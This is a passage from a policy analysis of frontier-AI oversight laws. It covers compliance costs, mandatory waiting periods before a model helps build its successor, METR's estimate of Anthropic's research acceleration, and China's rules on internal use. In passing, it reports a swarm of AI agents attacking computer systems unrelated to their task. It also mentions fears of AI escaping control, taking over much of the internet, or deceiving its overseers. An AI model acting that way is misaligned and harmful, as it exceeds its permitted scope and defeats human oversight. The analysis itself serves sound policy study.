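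Rinehart, who is skeptical of these laws, then asked three chatbots to estimate the work as if they were compliance officers. For the federal rule, their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year. He repeated the exercise for the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), using an early version of the bill that included third-party audits. Those estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, which he describes as roughly one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but even this skeptic's highest figure, again at $500 an hour, comes to only $1.4 million.

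Legislative analyses mostly estimate what a law will cost the state, not developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) puts the Department of Justice's costs at about $2 million a year, including eight staff, and gives no figure for developers. It assessed a July 2025 draft that still included a yearly audit. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimates that a separate proposal for a California commission to oversee frontier developers would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, funded mostly by fees, assessments and penalties. The office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment decisions in response.

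The Future Society estimated the cost of the duties for general-purpose models in the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest under discussion in 2023. It assumed that a developer would add five full-time staff for at least three months to test each model, hire outside evaluators, and pay a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for checking its own compliance). For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment.

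The Future Society's figure of 0.42% makes compliance look inexpensive because it counts the purchase of all the necessary chips as part of the investment. It put the investment for a model trained with 10^25 operations at €234 million, whereas the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training one at tens of millions. If training costs €50 million, the compliance bill of about €1 million is 2% of it. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, and its estimate predates the final law. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's code of practice gives no figure and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

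In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who worked on the official cost study replied that the think tank had misread their work. Their highest figures were for companies that had none of the required procedures, and many companies already had some. The draft Act then dealt mainly with "high-risk" uses such as hiring, so neither side's total applies to frontier developers. But the same disagreement over which costs count as new comes up with every later estimate.

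Frontier developers already do much of what the laws require. Rinehart quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, as writing that it would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing. Bores had an interest in saying so, but the details of the law support him to some extent. Wiley notes that a New York developer can meet the duty to publish a transparency report through a system card, which many developers already issue with a new model.

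Companies' own conduct is harder to interpret. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, note that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers chose to sign the EU's code. But the code is a way of meeting duties that already bind the companies it covers, so signing it shows that they think compliance is feasible, not that they think it is cheap. Anthropic's plans for its own oversight are more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share filing to mean that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators unilaterally but insists that its other proposals for slowing AI development apply to the whole industry. If he is right, at least one leading developer does not expect to lose much ground to rivals by having embedded evaluators.

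A second law with similar duties costs a developer less than the first. New York's governor had complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and vague duties mean more work for lawyers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the amended act's closer match with California's law could make it easier to comply with both. METR considers the two laws so similar that its guide to frontier AI regulation discusses New York's separately only in a short note on the differences.

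### Why smaller developers pay a larger share

Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. The Future Society estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute raises compliance costs by about 70%, from €0.8 million to €1.4 million, while the investment grows 33-fold. Compliance costs therefore fall from 1.34% to 0.07% of the investment. A small developer can't hire a lawyer for only the part-time work each law creates, and its few senior researchers may have to answer the regulator's questions themselves.

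Rules that cover many small organizations can be expensive in total even when each organization pays little. Rinehart cites official estimates that California's new privacy rules on automated decisions would cost businesses about $835 million in the first year, assuming they could apply to as many as 52,326 companies. A California bill on automated decisions could cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*. Both measures cover organizations that use AI, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a law that covers a few developers.

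Legislators have tried to spare small developers by setting thresholds, such as California's $500 million in yearly revenue. New York originally based its threshold on the cost of a developer's compute, then agreed to switch to California's revenue figure (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). *SB 53 FAQs*, a defense of the California bill, answers the worry that a patchwork of state laws would bankrupt small developers by noting that the bill placed no new duties on them.

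The EU relies first on compute and sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The drafters of its code expected the safety duties to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, but the threshold would have caught about 33 models, according to interface, a think tank. A compute threshold also catches more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, unless officials raise it.

Even among companies above a revenue threshold, the cost of oversight varies widely as a share of sales. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, Alexander's $25 million would be 5% of a year's sales. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the same sum would be less than 0.1% of its annual sales. If the smaller company's actual costs are closer to Rinehart's estimates, it would pay about 0.3% of its annual sales.

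Revenue is also a strange threshold for rules on internal use. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and use it only for its own research. With almost no sales, it would be exempt from the heavier duties in California and New York, including the regular summaries of risk from internal use.

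## How much would mandatory waits or approvals slow a developer?

A mandatory wait adds almost nothing to a developer's bills, but it takes away research time, which money can't easily replace once models help build their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as its models have. The delay also carries over to the next model, because the current one starts helping to build it later.

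On current evidence, a 14-day wait would probably delay a leading developer by a few days per model, and a 60- to 90-day wait by two weeks or more. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an approval requirement, because the delay depends on how long the agency takes.

### How much AI already speeds up the work

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its own models.

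METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

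METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers who work faster need more compute to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its compute for experiments at the same time. When Tadepalli counts that expansion separately, AI's share falls below half. The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the effect of the extra compute, since Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction still matters for a waiting period, which would take away a model but leave the compute.

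The baseline could also be misleading. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline period began before developers had released such models, so part of the speedup may come from comparing later progress with a slow early period. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the ways it could be wrong.

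Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

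A twofold speedup is still the best single estimate, higher than some well-informed people expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

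### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

Dario Amodei argued for slowing down in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

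The plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do even if its rivals did not. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone could verify compliance. Amodei thought an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

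In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how directly one model could help build the next. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, but not to restrict mundane uses such as writing code that filters data. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

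Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

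According to the newspaper, commercial pressure explains the gap between the 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. That seems right, since Anthropic evidently thinks it can manage two weeks on its own but that its competitors should share a longer wait.

### What a fixed wait costs

Suppose a developer's research moves at speed s1 with the model it already uses and at speed s2 with its new one. During a wait of W days it completes W × s1 units of work instead of W × s2. Doing the missing work later, at the new speed, takes W × (s2 − s1) / s2 days. The wait therefore sets the developer back by about

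W × (1 − s1/s2) days.

The table is an illustration. It sets s1 at 2, in line with METR's estimate that progress has doubled, but the values of s2 are invented.

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 days | 12 days | 15 days | 18 days |
| 3 | 5 days | 20 days | 25 days | 30 days |
| 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 38 days | 45 days |

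A mandatory wait delays the developer by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the older model. A 75-day wait would set the developer back by close to 75 days only if the new model were so much better that work done with the old one added little by comparison.

METR's estimates give a rough upper limit on how much a wait would have delayed a developer in the recent past. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it, instead of 2 times. Losing all AI help for 75 days would then set the company back 30 days. If AI's share is less than half, as Tadepalli calculates, the setback would be under 19 days. A wait takes away only the newest model, so the delay would have been shorter than either figure, but future models may add more to the speedup.

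It is easy to overestimate s2 by confusing the speed of researchers with the speed of progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, estimates that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, although progress has only doubled. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
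2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a still larger boost to keep up the pace.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost. In Cotra's model, a new AI that made researchers twice as fast would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2). A 75-day wait would then set the developer back about 22 days, rather than the 38 days it would lose if progress doubled.

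The formula omits several things, some of which would increase the slowdown. It covers only one model, but the law would apply to each new one. A developer that trained four such models a year and lost 15 days on each would lose 60 days a year. The formula also assumes that each wait ends before the next model is ready. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has discussed a rule under which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research. If new models arrived every three months and each raised research speed by 25%, the developer would initially be working three generations behind, at about half the speed its newest model would allow.

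Other factors that the estimate leaves out would reduce the slowdown. Under Anthropic's version of the rule, staff can spend the wait testing the new model, using it for safety research or preparing experiments to run afterwards. Some of the wait may also overlap with testing that the company would have done anyway. If a developer already tests each model for ten days before its researchers may use it, a 14-day rule adds only four days, and at the speeds in the first row of the table the developer loses less than one day of progress.

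Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports median results from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which tries to add up these effects. All the results are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
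| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures assume that the wait applies repeatedly throughout the period. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes a start in January 2027 and coverage of every small improvement, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Eight waits that each caused a 15-day delay would add up to roughly 126 days, so the result is consistent with the modest delay from a single wait in the table above.

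By contrast, the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay is only two to three days in Lifland's model, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Research continued during those six weeks, so the company lost little of what the forecast depends on.

### Too little or too much?

Most of the detailed criticism of Amodei's plan comes from people who think it does too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would then delay the escape by 84 days even if all progress stopped during them, and by about 17 days at the speeds in the first row of the table. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its rivals do. Gould and Bostock note that the proposed wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.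 Lifland likes waiting periods but would make them longer, and thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

Trump and Sacks have argued against strict regulation and official approvals in general, without estimating the effects of a wait. Lifland's figures could support their case, since a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up much of a short lead over China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's outline addresses Sacks's objection about product liability because it would leave existing liability in place.

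The two groups of critics can't both be right about the size of the delay. If a 75-day wait slows progress by two weeks per model, it gives safety researchers little extra time, but it is also a weak reason to fear losing the lead. Its main benefit would then be the chance to find faults in a model before that model helps build another. That benefit depends on what developers do during the wait, and it would be much smaller under a rule that required them only to wait.

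The details of the rule could considerably change how much a wait slows a developer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes starting the wait when the developer files a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor. The developer could file an early version and keep training, so researchers could start using a slightly weaker model sooner. The wait would initially be 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, because some faults, such as those in swarms of agents or very long tasks, take time to appear.

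Some proposals would require a developer to release a model publicly for months before using it for its own research. A foreign developer with access to the released model could then use it for research before the company that made it could. That is a good reason for anyone worried about rivals to prefer a wait that begins when training ends.

### Approval requirements

A fixed wait ends on a known date, so a developer can schedule safety tests, assign researchers to other projects and time the next training run around it. A review for approval has no known end date unless the law sets a deadline. Suppose a review is equally likely to take 20 days or 130. The average is 75 days, so the formula gives the same expected slowdown as a fixed 75-day wait, but the developer has to plan for both outcomes. If its next model is ready on day 100, the model under review may be out of date before a 130-day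 review ends.

Drug approval shows how long reviews can take and how much that depends on the regulator. A 1992 reform let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target times for its reviews. Its median review time later fell by more than half, to about 9.9 months, according to figures Abiri cites. Even that would be very slow for AI. If a developer had to wait 9.9 months, or about 300 days, to use a new model, it would lose 60 days of progress if the model raised research speed from 2 to 2.5, and 150 days if it raised it to 4. Both figures are probably too low, since newer models would be ready before the review ended.

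An AI regulator might not take that long, because drug reviewers assess evidence from years of patient trials and nothing similar exists for a new model. But drug reviewers also have established methods for judging whether a product is safe enough, which AI evaluators lack. Lifland thinks that, given the current science of risk assessment, a government deciding whether to block a model cannot avoid contested judgment calls. A developer could spend months arguing with an agency about what the test results mean.

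METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If reviewing one model took as much effort, an agency that handled twenty models a year would need roughly a dozen full-time evaluators. That is a small number, but the agency would have to compete with developers to hire them. During the assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. The assessment took eleven weeks, covered only questions about one company's pace of research, and left wide uncertainty, so a full safety review could easily take longer.

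Amodei's November outline would let the government block in-house training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process. This is lighter than an approval requirement, because the developer may proceed unless the government acts. The FDA has a similar rule for early drug trials, which a company can generally begin 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency puts them on hold. A law on internal AI use could set a 75-day wait and let the government object before it ended. A developer that met no objection would lose no more time than under a fixed wait alone, but an agency with too few evaluators might run out of time and let a dangerous model through.

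## Are Chinese developers freer in their in-house work?

Chinese developers are freer on paper, though the gap is smaller than opponents of American regulation suggest. A Chinese company generally has to complete a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public, but China has no binding rule written specifically for internal use. American developers have a few duties specific to internal use under state law, none of which stops their work. The statutes therefore give some support to the second premise of the competitive disadvantage objection, that foreign rivals do not slow down. But they are an incomplete guide, because Chinese officials can also give companies instructions that aren't in any published rule.

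### What China requires before a public release

China has regulated AI services for years, as Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). Its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms include safeguards against addiction among minors. Its 2022 rules require labels on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI has generated or altered. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other regulators issued measures on generative AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). These measures are still formally "interim".

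Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The full English text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Graylin and Rosenwasser say the duty applies to every public-facing service, which is slightly broader than the article, though a general-purpose chatbot could hardly avoid it. They report that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The measures have no revenue or compute threshold, so a small Chinese company may have to file where an American start-up would not.

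The duties are mostly about content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", keep out material that incites subversion, label images and video, and report illegal content they find. The measures don't mention models that evade their developer's control. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment identified control of information as the rules' central goal. Passing the review is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to use in-house.

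Such rules can delay a chatbot's public release without stopping the research behind it, as happened with Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Baidu presented the chatbot on March 16, 2023 and opened it to the general public five and a half months later, on August 31. Regulators were still writing the rules for much of that time. They published a draft in April and a final version in July, which took effect on August 15. While it waited, Baidu went without public users and their feedback, but it gave access to invited users and business customers and continued its research, announcing a new version of the underlying model in June.

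### Where the 2023 measures stop

The asymmetry claim rests mainly on Article 2, which limits the measures to services for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies and research institutions that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering it to the public. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the article as excluding "research and internal applications". The April draft had covered research and development, so the regulators seem to have narrowed the scope on purpose.

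A coding agent that only employees use would fall outside the measures even if its developer also runs a public chatbot, because the article's opening sentence confines the measures to the provision of public services. One could argue, though it would be a stretch, that Alibaba or DeepSeek loses the exclusion by running a chatbot. The exclusion covers organizations that "have not provided generative AI services" to the public, and every leading Chinese developer has.

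Once a model serves the public, some duties also cover its development. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data and consent for the use of personal information. Article 8 requires clear rules for the people who label data. Under Article 19, inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. An inspector would learn a good deal about the public model this way, but the article gives no similar right to examine a stronger model that only the company's researchers use.

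### Other laws that reach inside a company

China's cybersecurity and data laws have no general exception for internal use. A company that trains a model on personal information has to comply with the Personal Information Protection Law even if nobody outside the company uses the model. Under incident-reporting rules that took effect in November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, whereas California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents involving AI. The Chinese deadline would probably apply if an in-house agent badly damaged its developer's systems, but probably not if a model deceived its overseers without damaging anything.

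Some Chinese scholars want to build AI governance on this foundation. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated an article on the subject by Professor Zou Zugeng. The Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily published the article, and other party media reprinted it. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specify what a developer must do about its own models.

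Ethics review comes closest to a binding rule on in-house research. Under the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, companies whose AI research involves ethically sensitive matters must set up a review committee. Outside experts must also examine the committee's decision for a short list of projects, including the development of models that can mobilize public opinion. On paper, this requires approval for research, which American AI law does not. However, the first reviewers work for the company, and the trigger is again a model's influence on the public, so using a model to write code for its successor would not obviously qualify.

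### Duty by duty

The American entries below come from California, New York and Illinois law, except for the voluntary federal review, which Graylin and Rosenwasser trace to a June 2026 executive order.

| Duty | US, public release | US, internal use | China, public service | China, internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review beforehand | Voluntary federal cybersecurity review | None | Security assessment | Ethics review of some research |
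| Registration | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Algorithm filing | None |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, the same framework | None | None |
| Regular reports on risk | With each new model | Summaries to a state agency | None | None |
| Incident reports | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Illegal content and cybersecurity incidents | Cybersecurity incidents |
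| Outside checks | Illinois audit, from 2028 | Illinois audit, from 2028 | Inspection by regulators | No power specific to AI |

China is stricter than the United States about public services in the two ways that most affect speed, advance review and inspection. The objectors are right that American developers have more duties for internal use. But all the American duties listed for internal use are light oversight, which probably costs the largest developers less than 1% of their research spending, not counting staff time and monitoring. A Chinese rival without those duties saves about the same share, which is too little to change who leads.

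If Congress adopted a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the comparison would change, because no Chinese rule requires anything similar and an American developer could lose two weeks or more on each new model. The difference between the two countries' rules is therefore a much better argument against waiting periods and approval requirements than against existing state laws.

### Standards, plans and promises

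China's official guidance focuses less on public services than its binding rules do. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described the second version as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

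The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), addresses internal use more directly. Its preface says that AI is already beginning to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. One section gives safety guidelines for model research and development, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents. The framework also calls innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, and ignoring the guidelines is not illegal.

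Such documents can gain legal force later. In 2024 TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services, which providers then used in the assessments they file with regulators. Those assessments currently apply to public release, so guidelines on in-house research would need a new legal basis. Another soft standard is a safety test for large models, which a state-led project has begun to build (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Its targets include data leaks and hallucinations, which have little to do with whether a model can safely help build its successor.

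On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). That life cycle includes development, so binding standards could close much of the gap in the table. But AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in the reports it summarized, and nobody outside the government knows whether the standards will be mandatory.

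Chinese companies have also made safety promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, promising to set up safety teams and test their models for risks. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul that May, along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training where appropriate, so those commitments cover in-house work. Neither set of commitments carries a penalty. American developers have made similar promises, but California can now fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework.

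### How seriously does Beijing take the risk?

China is more likely to regulate internal use if its leaders think in-house models are dangerous. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), a LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk that such an authoritative outlet had used.

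Earlier in the year, President Xi Jinping had similarly called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, in a speech quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants international limits on AI development, and its memo collects encouraging statements rather than a representative sample.

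However, CAICT, a state think tank, ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority" in a report summarized by the newsletter AI Safety in China. CAICT considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and advised long-term monitoring. An official who accepted that ranking would see little reason to hold up a company's research now.

The essay in Qiushi, a party journal, does not bind companies, but it could still matter. Sheehan's 2023 study found that ideas debated by Chinese scholars, think tanks and journalists often ended up in binding regulation. Concern about addictive or unfair algorithms, for example, led to a set of rules and a registry. The idea that the Qiushi essay will lead to a rule on in-house agents is much more speculative.

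### What the state can do without a statute

Chinese officials have already shaped developers' in-house work without a published AI rule. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that after Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it in order to build demand for domestic chips. The H200 was better than the domestic chips available to them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, and that failed training runs then delayed its next model.

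If those accounts are right, Chinese policy has slowed in-house research more than any American safety law has. The size of the delay is unknown because there are no public figures on how much compute Chinese developers gave up.

The state also has leverage over people and ownership. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention that the state holds "golden shares" in leading AI companies, small stakes that usually carry special rights over decisions. With these tools, officials could probably order a company to stop using a dangerous model without waiting for a new law.

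But the known interventions were aimed at making China self-reliant in chips and protecting secrets. None of them is evidence that officials have restricted a company's internal use of a model because they thought it unsafe. A state that wants its developers to catch up could use the same leverage to speed them up.

The United States can also act without a statute on AI safety. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a possible way around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone until the government reversed the order.

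Such a ban could disrupt internal use far more abruptly than a quarterly risk summary would. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that it locks most engineers at American developers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are now American citizens.

### Two readings of the record

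Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China has already shown the restraint American companies said they were waiting for. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. They compare American, European and Chinese policy in seven areas, from pre-release review to the social safety net, but internal use is not one of them. The 700 filings are for public services, so they offer little reassurance about recursive self-improvement.

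Objectors can point to Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri quotes, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its AI companies a "short-term competitive advantage" over American and European ones. The history of the 2023 measures fits her view. According to Abiri, the final version dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for truthful output. The Future of Privacy Forum found that regulators also added three pro-business articles, one of which provides for "tolerant and cautious" management of generative AI.

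The objectors have the better case on the written law about internal use. Their inference that Chinese developers work without interference is weaker, and so is their inference that the present difference in duties is large enough to matter, since American duties are few and several have not yet taken effect.

Outsiders cannot tell how free Chinese developers are in practice. China publishes filings for public services, but no public register shows which models companies use in-house, how much of their research those models do, or what officials privately tell the companies. Abiri notes that Beijing's policymaking is so opaque that scholars have to infer intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. Informal instructions are even harder to trace. A lack of reported safety interventions could mean that none took place or that nobody disclosed them.

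American practice is only somewhat easier to observe, since developers' risk summaries are confidential and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment.

### The same argument in Beijing

American opponents of regulation cite competition with China, and Chinese officials describe AI in similar terms. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, while also warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The computer scientist Gao Wen, writing in People's Daily, described AI as a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. Abiri, who collects these statements, sees them as a counterpart to the American argument for giving up regulation in order to move faster.

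Chinese leaders kept strict content controls while they loosened other parts of the 2023 measures, so competition with the United States did not override their concern for political stability. Competition seems to have had more influence where the party saw less at stake. If Chinese leaders come to see losing control of AI as a threat to their own rule, they might accept slower research to prevent it. Otherwise, they have a competitive reason to keep Article 2's exclusion, which gives Chinese companies freedom in their in-house work.

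Each government can therefore point to the other as a reason to leave internal use alone. An American opponent of regulation can cite Article 2, and a Chinese opponent can cite the lack of any federal law in the United States. Neither argument shows that a country would gain much by holding back from regulation, but both arguments would be weaker if the two countries adopted the same rule.

### A possible start on reciprocal rules

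During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The official texts nearly match, though the White House wrote "SI incidents" where China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

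Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

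The agreement does not limit anyone's research. But a government can warn the other side about an accident with an unreleased model only if it learns of the accident. American developers report critical safety incidents to state agencies, and no federal AI law requires them to tell the federal government. Chinese developers must report serious cybersecurity incidents, but a model's attempt to evade control might not count as one. A working channel would give both governments a reason to require such reports from their developers. Incident reporting takes little time away from research, so it would be one of the easier duties for the two countries to adopt together.

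## Could China take the lead if American developers slowed down?

Oversight that delays American developers by days or a few weeks is very unlikely to put China ahead. The best public Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly three to nine months, depending on the measure, and the United States has around seven to nine times as much compute as China. A slowdown of a year or more would be riskier, particularly if Chinese developers could buy many American chips during that time. The hardest question is whether AI-driven research will make a lead of a few weeks much more valuable than it has been so far.

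### How far behind are Chinese models?

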